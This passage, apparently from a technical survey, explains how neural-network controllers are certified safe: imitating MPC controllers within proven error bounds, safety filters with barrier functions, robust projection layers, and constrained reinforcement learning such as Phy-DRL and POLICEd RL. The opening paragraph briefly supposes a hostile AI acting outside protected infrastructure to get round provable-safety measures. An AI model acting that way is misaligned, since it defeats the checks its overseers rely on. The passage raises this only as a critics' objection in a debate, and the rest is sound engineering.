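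Advocates say that physicists have precise laws for almost everything in daily life, and that engineers already use reliable models derived from those laws or tested against experiments. Critics reply that these models are approximations, and that engineers often rely on measurements because they can't calculate a material's behaviour from fundamental physics. A proof based on such a model holds only where the model is accurate. Critics also note that a hostile AI could act outside the protected infrastructure. Advocates concede that the years before most systems have proofs would be dangerous.

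Albarghouthi's narrower position fits the results so far. He considers it unrealistic to prove that a network recognises cats correctly, because nobody can define the task mathematically, but he thinks people can state and prove particular properties. A force limit or an energy inequality is such a property. The critics' objection applies fully to "causes no harm", because nobody has written an F for it that a verifier could use.

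## Replacing a trusted controller with a network of bounded error

Proofs about a controller's individual outputs, like those for ACAS Xu, don't show that the closed loop is safe. For some controllers, engineers can prove closed-loop safety by starting from a reference controller designed to work even when its actions are slightly wrong. Any network that stays close enough to this reference then keeps the whole system within its limits. The reference is usually a model predictive controller, and the hard part is establishing how close the network stays to it. Policies learned by trial and error have no such reference and need other methods.

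### Why imitate a controller that already works

Model predictive control (MPC) chooses every action by solving an optimisation problem. At each time step, the controller:

1. measures the current state;
2. uses a model of the system to find the cheapest sequence of actions for the next N steps that keeps all predicted states and actions within their limits;
3. applies the first action and discards the rest.

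Engineers call N the horizon. They like MPC because they can write the limits directly into the optimisation, but the solver has to finish before the next action is due.

Some machines leave a controller very little time to compute each action. Schwan, Jones and Kuhn (2022), in *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming*, describe a power converter that needs a new action every 100 microseconds from a cheap 80-megahertz microcontroller. A small network imitating an MPC controller took 22 to 27.5 microseconds per action on this chip. Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, timed both kinds of controller on a laptop for a simulated chemical reactor. The solver took 20.73 milliseconds on average and the network 0.59. Their slowest times, which matter more when each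 action has a deadline, were 86 and 1.85 milliseconds.

If the system is linear and the cost quadratic, engineers can also calculate the MPC action for every state in advance and store it as a table of regions, each with its own linear formula. The number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of states and limits. Fabiani and Goulart (2021), in *Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers*, calculated such tables for masses connected by springs. Adding a second control input to one system raised the number of regions from 2,235 to 9,161, and for four larger problems the calculation had not finished after an hour. Schwan and colleagues cite earlier work on a system with only two state variables, where the table needed 518 kilobytes of memory and a network needed 17.

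HardNet++ also replaced an MPC solver with a network and repaired the network's outputs. The methods below instead bound how far the network's actions can be from the solver's.

### How a small action error grows

Suppose the network's action always differs from the MPC action by at most ε. The effect on the system depends on two Lipschitz constants. A one-unit change in the action changes the next state by at most L_u units, and a one-unit change in the present state, with the same action, changes the next state by at most L_x units.

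Take L_u = 0.5, L_x = 1.1 and ε = 0.02, and compare the states predicted by the MPC plan with the states that result if every action in the plan is off by up to ε:

1. After one step, the state is off by at most L_u·ε = 0.01.
2. In the second step, this error can grow by the factor L_x, and a new action error adds another 0.01. The state is now off by at most 1.1 × 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.021.
3. After n steps, the errors add up to at most L_u·ε·(1 + L_x + … + L_xⁿ⁻¹), which is the same as

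L_u·ε·(L_xⁿ − 1)/(L_x − 1).

For n = 10 this is 0.01 × 15.9, or about 0.16. How quickly the bound grows after that depends mainly on L_x:

| Steps | L_x = 0.9 | L_x = 1 | L_x = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 20 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| 30 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1.64 |

When L_x is below 1, the system damps old errors and the bound never exceeds 0.1. When L_x is 1, the bound is n·L_u·ε. When L_x is above 1, the bound grows exponentially.

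### Tightening the limits

To make room for these errors, engineers design the original controller with stricter limits than the real ones. If a cart's position must not exceed 1 metre, the plan has to keep it below 0.99 metres after one step and below about 0.84 after ten. The action limits need a margin of ε as well, so the plan limits a 10-newton motor to 9.98 newtons. Fabiani and Goulart point out that clipping the network's action to the real limits also works. Clipping can't increase the error, because the MPC action is already within the limits.

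The margins cover only N steps, but this is enough even if the controller runs for years, because each new plan starts from the measured state, which removes the accumulated prediction error. However, the solver must be able to find a new plan every time, even though the last action was slightly wrong.

One candidate is the rest of the old plan. In the example, the real state after one step is up to 0.01 away from the predicted one. If the controller keeps to the remaining actions, this difference can grow to 0.01 × 1.1⁹ = 0.0236 by the old plan's tenth step, which is the new plan's ninth. The margin is 0.1594 for a tenth step and 0.1358 for a ninth, so the limit loosens by the same 0.0236. The same holds at every other step, so the remaining actions still satisfy the limits.

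The plan is now one action short. Designers therefore require every plan to end in a small region around the target where a simple backup controller works, and this controller supplies the missing action. The action error must be small enough that the backup controller can still return the state to the region, which further limits ε.

Alsmeier and colleagues use an existing theorem to turn this argument into a guarantee. If a plan exists at the start, then one exists at every later step, the state stays within its limits, and the state approaches the target to within a distance that depends on the size of the errors. The theorem covers any controller within ε of the MPC controller, whether or not it is a neural network.

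The margins can remove much of a system's allowed range of states. Alsmeier and colleagues also simulated a drone that flies straight up and down, with L_x = 1.05, L_u = 0.05 and an allowed thrust error of 3 newtons. With a horizon of 30 steps, the largest margin removed 31 percent of the allowed range of altitudes and 37 percent of that of velocities. By the same formula, a horizon of 47 steps would leave no allowed velocity at the 46th step.

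Schwan and colleagues avoid this growth with tube MPC, which adds a simple feedback rule that steers the state back towards the planned path. If such a rule reduced the effective L_x from 1.1 to 0.9, the margin in the example would never exceed 0.1. The feedback uses some of the motor's force, which leaves less for the plan. Alsmeier and colleagues warn that feedback doesn't automatically make errors shrink, so engineers have to show that it does for their own system.

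### Testing the error at random

Once engineers know which ε the MPC controller can tolerate, they have to show that the network stays within it. Hertneck and colleagues (2018) did this statistically. They tested the trained network at random and used Hoeffding's inequality to judge whether the error bound held, according to Alsmeier and colleagues. If the network fails, engineers generate more training examples and retrain it.

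Hoeffding's inequality limits how misleading a random sample can be. If engineers run M independent tests, the probability that the observed pass rate exceeds the true one by t or more is at most

e^(−2Mt²).

With M = 23,026 and t = 0.01, this probability is 1 percent. If the network passes all the tests, engineers can be 99 percent confident that it would pass at least 99 percent of all such tests. (When there are no failures at all, a sharper calculation needs only 459 tests, because a network with a true pass rate below 99 percent would pass that many in a row less than 1 percent of the time.)

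The number of tests doesn't depend on the number of state variables or the size of the network, and the system can be nonlinear. But the remaining 1 percent matters more for a controller than for a model that makes isolated predictions. If a controller makes 160 decisions in a run and each has an independent 1 percent chance of an excessive error, about 80 percent of runs contain at least one. Engineers can avoid this problem by treating a whole run from a random starting state as one test. The result then applies only to starting states drawn the same way as in the tests, and it can't be used to predict which runs will fail.

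### Calculating the exact worst error

For linear systems, Fabiani and Goulart calculate the largest difference between the network's action and the MPC action instead of relying on statistics. With a quadratic cost and linear limits, the MPC action is a piecewise linear function of the state, and so is the output of a ReLU network. An integer-programming solver can therefore use the kind of encoding described for verification to find the state where the two differ most, without needing the full table of regions.

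If the network's worst-case error is small, the system gets close to the target but may not reach it. Suppose the MPC controller brings the state 10 percent closer to the target at each step, and the network's action is always 0.02 too high. With L_u = 0.5, the error adds 0.01 per step, and the state settles 0.1 away from the target. If the action error is instead at most a tenth of the distance to the target, that distance falls by at least 5 percent per step. Fabiani and Goulart therefore add a second condition, a limit on the Lipschitz constant of the error near the target.

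They tested the method on two to four masses joined by springs and dampers, with four to eight state variables and actions between −1 and 1. The networks had between 41 and 73 units. The "slope" in the table is the Lipschitz constant of the error near the target:

| System | Worst error | Allowed error | Slope | Allowed slope | Time for worst error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.002 | 1.52 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 13 s |
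| b | 0.007 | 1.78 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 225 s |
| c | 0.283 | 1.00 | 1.49 | 0.14 | 1,179 s |
| d | 0.009 | 0.72 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 825 s |
| e | 0.007 | 0.71 | 0.001 | 0.12 | 1,083 s |
| f | 0.031 | 0.47 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 2,126 s |

All six networks met the first condition easily, and four met the second. The first condition was not demanding here, because dampers bring the masses to rest without any control. A controller that never pushed would differ from the MPC action by at most 1, so it would meet the first condition in systems a and b. Fabiani and Goulart also numerically estimated some of the quantities behind the allowed values, which makes the certificates less exact than the worst errors.

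The computing time depended more on the number of control inputs than on the number of state variables. Systems e and f have the same number of state variables, but f has an extra input and took twice as long. All of this computation happens before the controller is used.

Schwan and colleagues applied the same idea to a model of the power converter, which has two state variables, current and voltage. The controller's action is the fraction of time that a switch is on. They designed a tube MPC controller to withstand action errors of up to 0.1, then trained a network with two layers of 50 units on 5,000 of its decisions. The solver found a worst-case error of 0.073, which is within that tolerance. For the linear model, this proves that from any state where the MPC controller has a plan, the network respects the limits and brings the converter into a small region around the target. The software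 can then switch to a simple linear controller to reach the target itself.

Karg and Lucia's output range analysis uses integer programming to calculate which actions and next states the network can produce, without measuring its distance to an MPC controller. Fabiani and Goulart describe it as one integer program for each limit on the actions and states. Suppose a system follows the rule next x = 1.1·x + 0.5·u, where u is the network's action, and x starts between −1 and 1. If the solver shows that the next x is also between −1 and 1 for every such x, the same holds at every later step, so the state never leaves the interval. A network can pass this check while differing greatly from any MPC controller. But the check needs a set that the state never leaves, and staying inside a set doesn't mean the state approaches the target, so stability requires a further argument.

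### Deriving the error from the training examples

Alsmeier and colleagues' method also handles nonlinear systems. It limits the error before training by placing the training examples close enough together. As with the maximum deviation, the gap between two functions can't change faster than the sum of their Lipschitz constants, here L_MPC for the MPC controller and L_NN for the network. If the two actions differ by at most the training error ε_D at every example, the error at a state x, a distance d from the nearest example, is at most ε_D + (L_MPC + L_NN)·d. To keep it below ε, engineers need an example within a distance of

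δ = (ε − ε_D)/(L_MPC + L_NN)

of every state.

The main test was a simulated reactor whose four state variables are chemical concentrations. The action is the concentration of one chemical in the feed, between 1 and 1.5 moles per litre. Alsmeier and colleagues allowed an action error of 0.05 and a training error of 0.01. With L_MPC = 3.15 and L_NN = 3.5, δ was 0.006 moles per litre, and covering the states required 6.4 million examples.

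The network's largest error on these examples was 0.0014. In 100 simulated runs with 16,000 decisions in total, it broke no limits, and its largest error was 0.00086.

L_NN is a proven bound that the training procedure enforces by scaling down the weights, but L_MPC is only an estimate. Alsmeier and colleagues measured how fast the MPC action changes at 10,000 states, and it may change faster at some state they didn't measure. If it changed three times as fast in some region, the error bound there would be about 0.09 instead of 0.05. They also estimated the reactor's own constants, L_x and L_u, numerically, so applying the proven theorem to the reactor relies on all these estimates.

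The method also requires the nearest example to lie in the same smooth region of the MPC controller's behaviour as x. In a nonlinear problem, the action can jump at the boundary between regions. Suppose an MPC controller steers a car 0.3 radians to the left when an obstacle is slightly to the right of centre, and 0.3 radians to the right when it is slightly to the left. An ordinary network is continuous, so it must be wrong by at least 0.3 radians somewhere near the centre, however many examples it is trained on. Alsmeier and colleagues acknowledge that the regions can have any shape, and that dense examples alone don't guarantee that the nearest one is in the same region as x.

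### Why more state variables need so many more examples

The number of examples grows exponentially with the number of variables, as it does in a grid of tests for the maximum deviation. The reactor's 6.4 million examples correspond to about 50 values for each of its four variables. At 20.73 milliseconds per solution, calculating all the MPC actions one after another would take about 37 hours. With 50 values per variable, it would take more than ten years for six variables and about 26,000 years for eight. The last two figures are too low if δ stays fixed, because the grid must become finer as variables are added.

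Halving δ in the reactor problem would multiply the number of examples by 16. Engineers can increase δ by accepting a larger ε, but this requires wider margins in the MPC design. They can also reduce L_NN, but a network whose output changes too slowly across states can't follow the MPC controller. Alsmeier and colleagues suggest dividing the state space into regions with separate Lipschitz constants, so that one steep region doesn't determine the spacing everywhere.

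Integer programming doesn't need a grid, and it certified networks for eight state variables in Fabiani and Goulart's tests. Those tests used linear systems and small networks, which are easier to certify, so the two sets of results don't show which method would do better on the same problem. The exact calculation is the natural choice for a linear system with a small network. Random testing gives a weaker guarantee, but it may be the only practical one of these methods for a nonlinear system with many variables.

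### Why good controllers can fail these conditions

Meeting the conditions makes a network safe if the assumptions hold, but many networks work well without meeting them. In Fabiani and Goulart's systems c and f, the error's slope was far too large to meet the conditions, yet the networks' control cost was only about 0.001 percent higher than the MPC controller's.

The conditions are strict because they assume that the largest error can occur at every state, always in the most harmful direction, and that the system amplifies it as much as it ever could. In the reactor simulations, the largest observed error was 58 times smaller than the bound Alsmeier and colleagues designed for. Real errors also change sign from state to state, so they partly cancel. Fabiani and Goulart note that errors just above the limit could in principle form a pattern that prevents the system from converging. Such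 a pattern is unlikely, but a bound on the size of the errors alone can't rule it out.

Schwan and colleagues get around this by checking the effect of the network's actions instead of their size. They measure progress by the cost of the best MPC plan from the current state, which acts as a Lyapunov function. If every action lowers this cost enough, the system approaches the target, at least from states sufficiently close to it. An error that pushes the system towards the target faster does not count against the network.

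They compared the two approaches on a simulated object moving without friction along a line. Fabiani and Goulart's conditions guaranteed that the object would get near the target if the action error was at most 0.167, but guaranteed convergence to the target only if the error was below 0.001. The larger networks met the first limit, but none met the second. The direct check proved convergence for nearly all the networks, including very small ones that had failed the first limit. It also succeeded for a power converter controller with a worst-case error of 0.24, almost a quarter of the full range of actions.

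The direct check requires solving a harder optimisation problem, with products of variables in its objective. The set of states from which the guarantee holds is also difficult to calculate, and Schwan and colleagues describe their inner estimate of this set as very conservative. A robust MPC design avoids that difficulty, because its guarantee covers every state from which the MPC controller can find a plan.

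### When the model of the system is wrong

An MPC controller predicts the future with a model, and so far the only error has been the network's. If the model's prediction of the next state can be wrong by up to ν, Alsmeier and colleagues add ν to the disturbance at every step. The margin after n steps becomes

(L_u·ε + ν)·(L_xⁿ − 1)/(L_x − 1).

In the earlier example, ν = 0.01 doubles the ten-step margin to 0.32. With ν = 0.05, the margin is 0.96, and the cart's limit of 1 metre shrinks to about 4 centimetres. A more accurate network can't remove the part of the margin due to ν, which remains even when ε is zero. In the reactor test, ν was 0.001 and L_u·ε was 0.0025. By the formula, together they used up about a quarter of each concentration's allowed range by the ninth predicted step.

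If the model is wrong by more than ν, the guarantee fails for both the network and the original controller. Suppose a fault in the reactor makes the feed 10 percent weaker than commanded. A command of 1.25 moles per litre then delivers 1.125, and the error of 0.125 is two and a half times the allowed 0.05. Comparing the network with the MPC controller would not reveal the fault, because both would give the same wrong command.

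Alsmeier and colleagues' closed-loop theorem also assumes that the extra disturbance is random and independent from one step to the next. They use this to show that the system will almost surely never land exactly on a state where the MPC action is irregular. They include mismatch between model and plant among the disturbances covered, but a weak feed produces a similar error in the same direction at every step, which is neither random nor independent. The margins require only that the disturbance stay below the bound ν, so a persistent error below ν affects the proof only at the states where the MPC action is irregular.

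Engineers who know which parts of a model are uncertain can describe the uncertainty more precisely. *Robust stabilization of polytopic systems via fast and reliable neural network-based approximations* (Fabiani and Goulart, 2022) studies linear systems whose coefficients can vary at every step, as long as the model remains a weighted average of several known models. For example, a vehicle's mass might lie anywhere between its empty and fully loaded values. The paper uses a different kind of reference controller, which shrinks a measure of distance to the target by a fixed factor under every permitted model.

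An action error adds a limited amount to this distance, so the state still approaches the target until the error offsets the controller's progress. In ten examples with two state variables, the worst-case errors were between 0.0007 and 0.026, below the allowed value in every case, and each took 76 to 164 seconds to calculate. The state is guaranteed to enter a copy of the starting region shrunk to at most 9 percent of its width. This guarantee holds however the coefficients vary within the stated range, but doesn't apply outside it.

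After deployment, software can check the assumption about ν by comparing each predicted next state with the measured one. If the sensors are accurate and the difference exceeds the total allowed for action and model errors, the guarantee no longer applies and the controller needs a fallback. Alsmeier and colleagues mention an existing method that checks each of the network's proposals during operation and substitutes an MPC-based action if necessary. Such checks take computing time at every step, which offsets some of the time saved by using the network.

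## Physical and safety limits on policies learned by trial and error

If there is no MPC controller for a network to imitate, developers can let a policy learn by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. At each step, the policy observes the state and chooses an action, and software returns a reward, a number that scores the result. Training adjusts the policy's weights to raise the total reward over time. Many designs use two networks, an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates how much reward will follow from a given action in a given state.

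Some errors are too dangerous to learn from, such as those a robot arm could make while practising in a factory. The standard way to add limits, as *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) describes it, is to keep the expected value of some quantity, such as the number of collisions per run, below a threshold. Like the constrained training described earlier, this restricts only an average, so a threshold of 0.01 permits an average of one collision in every 100 runs.

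### Three meanings of "physical constraint"

Researchers use the term "physical constraint" for limits on actions, limits on states, and laws of nature.

A limit on actions applies to the policy's output, so the output layers described earlier can enforce it. *Reduced Policy Optimization for Continuous Control with Hard Constraints* (2023) addresses cases where every action must satisfy nonlinear equations and inequalities that depend on the current state. It handles the equations in a construction stage and the inequalities in a projection stage.

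A limit on states, such as a region that a robot arm must not enter, is harder to enforce than a limit on actions. The policy affects the state only through the machine's response to its actions, so guaranteeing the limit requires some knowledge of that response.

Laws such as the conservation of energy hold in the real system whatever the policy does, so there is no need to impose them on the policy's actions. They can instead constrain the model that the policy uses to predict the results of those actions. If a model predicts motion that creates energy, it may wrongly show a cart coasting over a hill, and a policy that relies on it may switch off the motor too early. Hamiltonian networks are one remedy. Drgoňa, Nghiem and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Dynamics and Control*, describe another for predicting where vehicles will go. A network predicts only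 the steering and acceleration, and equations of motion turn these into a path, so the predicted path always respects the vehicle's physical limits.

They also describe models built so that they cannot predict runaway growth. A network converts measurements into coordinates in which the next state is a fixed matrix K times the current one. K is the product of three matrices, UΣV. U and V preserve lengths, and a sigmoid function keeps the stretching factors in Σ below 1, so each step shrinks the state. The guarantee requires U and V to preserve lengths by construction, because a penalty would not ensure that they do.

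A law can also guide the choice of actions directly, as it does in the particle-accelerator study described below.

### Safety filters

A safety filter enforces a limit on states by checking each action before the machine carries it out. If the proposed action is unsafe, the filter replaces it with the nearest safe one. Engineers often define "safe" with a barrier function h, which is positive at safe states and zero at the edge of the safe set. The filter solves

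minimise ‖u − u_p‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −c·h,

where u_p is the proposed action and c is a positive number that engineers choose. The condition lets h fall quickly when it is large, but only slowly near the edge. Since h can't shrink faster than e^(−ct), it never reaches zero. For many machines, dh/dt depends linearly on u, and the projection formula for one linear constraint gives the answer.

Suppose a car is a distance d from a wall and drives towards it at speed v. The action u is its acceleration towards the wall, and its brakes can decelerate it at a rate of at most b. If the barrier is h = d, then dh/dt = −v, which doesn't contain u, so the filter can't change dh/dt by adjusting u. Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr (2024) describe this problem in *POLICEd RL* using the constraint's "relative degree", the number of times one has to differentiate it before the action appears. A limit on position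 has relative degree 1 if the policy sets the speed and 2 if it sets the acceleration.

A better barrier subtracts the stopping distance:

h = d − v²/(2b).

Because d changes at the rate −v and v at the rate u, dh/dt = −v − v·u/b. Putting this into the condition gives

u ≤ b·(c·h/v − 1).

With b = 4 metres per second squared, c = 1 per second and v = 10 metres per second, the stopping distance is 12.5 metres. The filter then permits these accelerations:

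| Distance to wall (m) | h (m) | Largest permitted acceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 17.5 | +3 |
| 25 | 12.5 | +1 |
| 20 | 7.5 | −1 |
| 15 | 2.5 | −3 |
| 12.5 | 0 | −4 |
| 10 | −2.5 | −5 |

If the policy outputs +2 at 20 metres, the filter changes it to −1. At 10 metres, the condition requires more braking than the car has, so no safe action exists, and the car hits the wall at about 4.5 metres per second even with full braking. The filter prevents this only if it starts while h is at least zero. Full braking then always satisfies the condition, because it keeps h from falling.

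Limits can also conflict, leaving no safe action even though each limit alone would leave one. For example, if a lorry close behind makes it unsafe to brake harder than 2 metres per second squared, the car has no safe action at 15 metres either.

### Projecting onto stabilising actions

To be sure that a safe action always exists, engineers can build the filter around a controller that already provides one. Donti, Roderick and colleagues (2020), in *Enforcing robust control guarantees within neural network policies*, take this controller from robust control, a branch of engineering that designs for the worst disturbance within stated bounds. Their policies have to bring a system back to a target state, x = 0. They describe the system as

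dx/dt = Ax + Bu + Gw.

Here, w is an unknown disturbance, which also stands for errors in the model. Its size must never exceed ‖Cx + Du‖, and engineers must know all the matrices. The method has three steps:

1. Before training, a solver finds a linear controller u = Kx and a Lyapunov function V = xᵀPx that falls at a rate of at least αV under every permitted disturbance.
2. At each state, a neural network adds its own output to Kx to propose an action.
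3. A projection layer moves the proposal to the nearest action for which V still falls at the required rate, even under the worst permitted disturbance.

The set of allowed actions is never empty, because it always contains Kx.

For example, suppose a system has one state variable, dx/dt = x + u + w, where |w| is at most 0.5·|x|. With V = x² and α = 1, the worst disturbance makes dV/dt equal to 3x² + 2xu. Requiring this to be at most −x² gives u ≤ −2x when x is positive. At x = 1, the layer changes a proposed u of −1 to −2 but leaves −3 unchanged. The guarantee holds for any network weights, including those early in training.

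Donti and colleagues tested the method on five simulated systems: two random ones with five state variables each, a cart balancing a pole, a drone moving in a vertical plane, and a small electricity grid. The table compares ordinary PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, with the robust linear controller and with PPO plus the projection layer. The numbers are average losses over 50 runs, so lower is better. For the "worst" columns, Donti and colleagues computed a separate disturbance for each method to make its loss as high as possible within the permitted bounds.

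| System | PPO, normal | PPO, worst | Linear, normal | Linear, worst | Projected, normal | Projected, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, D = 0 | 21 | unstable | 253 | 1,009 | 33 | 2,321 |
| Random, D ≠ 0 | 82 | unstable | 199 | 1,900 | 80 | 1,669 |
| Cart and pole | 7.2 | 172.1 | 10.2 | 42.2 | 8.4 | 16.3 |
| Drone | 7.7 | 137.6 | 13.8 | 64.8 | 8.3 | 26.5 |
| Grid | 0.61 | unstable | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 8.91 |

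The projected policy never became unstable, and under normal conditions it beat the linear controller on every system. But the projection guarantees only that the state returns to the target, not that the cost is low. The policy's worst-case cost was more than twice the linear controller's on one random system and nine times as high on the grid.

A policy trained against an adversary, with no proof of stability, became unstable on both random systems. A robust MPC controller with such a proof failed on the drone. Donti and colleagues attribute this failure to numerical errors in the solver.

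For the cart and the drone, the bound on w holds only near the target, where a linear model is roughly right. Donti and colleagues therefore started each run inside a region that the state cannot leave while V is falling, and made sure the bound holds throughout that region. The guarantee does not cover runs that start outside it.

### Rewarding progress beyond a linear model

Cao, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Physics-Regulated Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also combine a linear controller with a neural network, but they put the safety condition into the reward instead of a projection layer. In Phy-DRL, their design, the action is the linear controller's output, F·s, plus the network's output, where s is the state. Engineers calculate F from a possibly inaccurate linear model of the machine.

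The same calculation gives a matrix P, which defines an ellipsoid-shaped safety envelope, sᵀPs ≤ 1, that lies entirely inside the limits on the state. With V = sᵀPs, the main part of the reward is

r = (V that the linear model predicts for the next step under F·s alone) − (V that the next step actually has).

The reward r increases the further the learned correction brings V below its predicted value. F and P ensure that the predicted V is at most α times the current V, where α is below 1. If r is at least α − 1 at every step, the next V is at most α·V + 1 − α, which can't exceed 1 when V starts at or below 1. For example, if α = 0.98, a state at the edge of the envelope, where V = 1, has a predicted V of at most 0.98, and a reward of at least −0.02 keeps the actual V at or below 1.

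The theorem is correct, but it assumes that r stays above α − 1 at every state, which training has to achieve. A high average reward doesn't prove that it has. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that checking the condition would require tests covering the whole envelope, which is not yet practical. They also warn that if the linear model is too inaccurate, there may be no policy that keeps the state inside the envelope. Donti and colleagues' guarantee doesn't depend on how well training succeeds, but it requires a bound on the model's error in advance.

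Phy-DRL can also build partial physical knowledge into the actor and critic. Suppose engineers know that a car's throttle should depend on its forward speed v and angular speed w, but not on its heading ζ. The software expands the inputs into products such as v², v·w and v·ζ. It then zeroes the weights that connect every product containing ζ to the throttle output, and cuts any connection in later layers that could bring ζ back, so later training cannot make the throttle respond to the heading. These edits restrict which inputs can affect an output, but they don't limit how large the output is.

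In a simulated cart-and-pole task, the cart's position had to stay between −0.9 and 0.9 and the pole's angle between −0.8 and 0.8. Cao and colleagues deliberately based the linear controller on a poor model without friction, and on its own it lost control even from a start inside the safety envelope. Phy-DRL kept the system inside the envelope when it started there, while the linear controller and a purely learned policy remained safe from a much smaller range of starting states. The two learned policies had the same network design and number of training steps, so Phy-DRL's advantage came from the linear controller and the reward, not from edited connections.

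The second task was to make a four-legged robot walk at a commanded speed on snowy or wet ground. Its body had to stay within 13 centimetres of a height of 24 centimetres and its heading within 0.17 radians of straight ahead, and its speed error could not exceed the commanded speed. Phy-DRL met these limits in all four test conditions, while the purely learned policy broke them in all four despite ten times as many training steps. The linear controller and a conventional one kept the robot within the limits only in what looked like the easiest case, a backward walk at 0.4 metres per second. In this task the purely learned policy also had a different network, so the result doesn't show how much each part of Phy-DRL contributed.

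### A buffer that pushes the state away

Phy-DRL needs a linear model, and barrier functions usually need a model that is accurate. Bouvier and colleagues' POLICEd RL works with a machine or simulator that engineers can run but have no equations for. It enforces one linear limit on the state, such as a maximum height, by placing a buffer region in front of the limit. Inside the buffer, the policy must never move the state closer to the limit.

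Neural networks would normally have to be verified to check this. Bouvier and colleagues avoid that step by using an existing training method, POLICE. It adjusts the network's biases so that each ReLU unit stays either on or off throughout a chosen region. The policy in the buffer is then an affine function, u = D·s + e, but it can be as complicated as necessary elsewhere.

Engineers also need a number ε, the most by which the machine's true response in the buffer can differ from some affine formula. They don't need to know the formula itself. The proof then requires only a check of the buffer's corners:

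1. At each corner, the limited quantity must fall at a rate of at least 2ε.
2. The affine approximation differs from the machine by at most ε, so at each corner it must show a fall of at least ε.
3. The policy and the approximation are both affine, so the approximate rate anywhere in the buffer is a weighted average of the rates at the corners. It is therefore a fall of at least ε everywhere.
4. The true rate differs from this by at most ε, so the quantity never rises in the buffer.

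The state never breaks the limit because it would have to cross the buffer first. When a policy acts in separate time steps, the buffer must also be wide enough that the state can't jump over it in one step. In Bouvier and colleagues' simplest example, a point moves at up to 1 unit per second in each direction and must not cross a line at a height of 0.7. The time step is 0.1 seconds, so a buffer from 0.6 to 0.7 is wide enough. The motion is exactly linear, so ε is zero, and engineers only have to check that the policy doesn't move the point upwards at the buffer's four corners.

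The task on a simulated inverted pendulum was to stop it from tilting further once it was between 0.1 and 0.2 radians from upright. Both POLICEd RL and ordinary PPO reached the maximum reward of 1,000. POLICEd RL satisfied the safety condition throughout this buffer region after 1,180 episodes, while PPO never did, even though it was trained with the same penalties.

The harder test was a simulated arm with seven joints that had to reach a target without its tip crossing a forbidden surface. Bouvier and colleagues ran each trained policy for 500 episodes. TD3 is a standard actor-critic algorithm, CPO is the algorithm from *Constrained Policy Optimization*, and PPO-Barrier learns a barrier function together with the policy:

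| Method | Reached target without violation | Episodes without violation | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| POLICEd RL | 93.4% | 100% | −16.2 |
| PPO-Barrier | 86.2% | 86.2% | −41.3 |
| TD3, no penalty in training | 48.8% | 53.4% | −45.7 |
| POLICEd RL, no penalty in training | 41.6% | 41.6% | −70.1 |
| TD3 | 12.0% | 28.4% | −45.2 |
| CPO | 2.0% | 89.9% | −96.7 |

CPO kept to the limit fairly often but almost never reached the target. Without penalties in training, POLICEd RL broke the limit in more than half of the episodes despite its affine buffer, because nothing pushed the policy to satisfy the condition at the corners. The rewards include a penalty for violations, so they partly repeat the violation counts. Bouvier and colleagues claim a 40 percent lead in safe completions, but their table shows a lead of only 7.2 percentage points over PPO-Barrier.

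A policy with a true violation rate of about 0.6 percent could still complete 500 episodes without a violation, so the claim of perfect safety depends on the proof, which in turn depends on ε. Bouvier and colleagues estimate ε from sampled actions and states. If the machine behaves less regularly between the samples, their estimate is too small and the guarantee fails. A larger estimate is safer but makes the condition harder to meet. The number of corners is also an obstacle, as it is for ConstraintNet, because it doubles with every state variable. Once trained, the policy runs as fast as an ordinary network because it has no filter to solve.

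POLICEd RL covers only limits of relative degree 1, so it can't stop the car that controls its acceleration. Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr (2024), in *Learning to Provably Satisfy High Relative Degree Constraints for Black-Box Systems*, extend it by making the permitted approach speed shrink with the remaining distance:

v ≤ β·d.

With β = 0.5 per second, the car may drive at 5 metres per second when it is 10 metres from the wall, but only at 1 metre per second when it is 2 metres away. A car at this limit has to brake at β·v to stay within it. If the brakes can slow the car by at most 4 metres per second squared, this is possible only up to 8 metres per second, so the buffer must start no more than 16 metres from the wall. The guarantee applies when the car enters the buffer below the speed limit. Bouvier and colleagues point out that inertia makes some violations physically unavoidable, and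 report enforcing limits this way on an inverted pendulum and a simulated space-shuttle landing.

### A formula that operators can read

All these designs leave people with a policy whose reasons they can't read. *Explainable physics-based constraints on reinforcement learning for accelerator controls* (Colen, Schram and colleagues, 2025) makes one part of the decision readable. It uses a simulation of CEBAF, an electron accelerator at Jefferson Lab in Virginia. The agent sets the strength of each of the 197 cavities that push electrons forwards in CEBAF's north section. The total energy gain must be 1,050 ± 2 million electronvolts (MeV). Within that limit, the agent should produce little heat and few trips, which are faults that shut down the beam.

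Ordinary TD3 receives a penalty when the energy is outside the permitted band and has to learn which settings caused the error. Colen and colleagues' agent also learns to predict the energy from the settings, and training uses this prediction to steer the policy towards the band, which remains a soft constraint. The predictor is either a neural network or a sum of simple terms from a list, such as single settings and products of settings, with a learned coefficient for each term.

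For a test problem with eight cavities, the learned formula was

E = 20.08 + 0.69·G₀ + 1.48·G₁ + 1.55·G₂ + 0.74·G₃ + 0.25·G₄ + 1.13·G₅ + 0.90·G₆ + 1.29·G₇,

where each G is the setting of one cavity. The list of terms included higher powers, but their coefficients came out close to zero. That agrees with the physics, since each cavity adds energy in proportion to its setting. The coefficients also closely matched the true ones in the simulator, both here and for all 197 cavities. An operator can read from the formula that raising G₂ by one unit adds 1.55 MeV. A negative coefficient would be an immediate warning, because it would mean that turning up a cavity slows the electrons down.

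The formula shows that the agent's estimate of energy is correct, but the actor and the critic are still ordinary neural networks, and nobody can tell from the formula how they weigh heat against trips. The formula therefore supports a narrower claim than Colen and colleagues' conclusion that operators can check whether the agent bases its decisions on correct physics.

On the full section, with heat and trips both counting towards the reward, eight training runs of each agent gave these averages:

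| Agent | Heat (watts) | Trips per hour | Runs ending in the energy band |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 2,753 | 1.55 | 0 of 8 |
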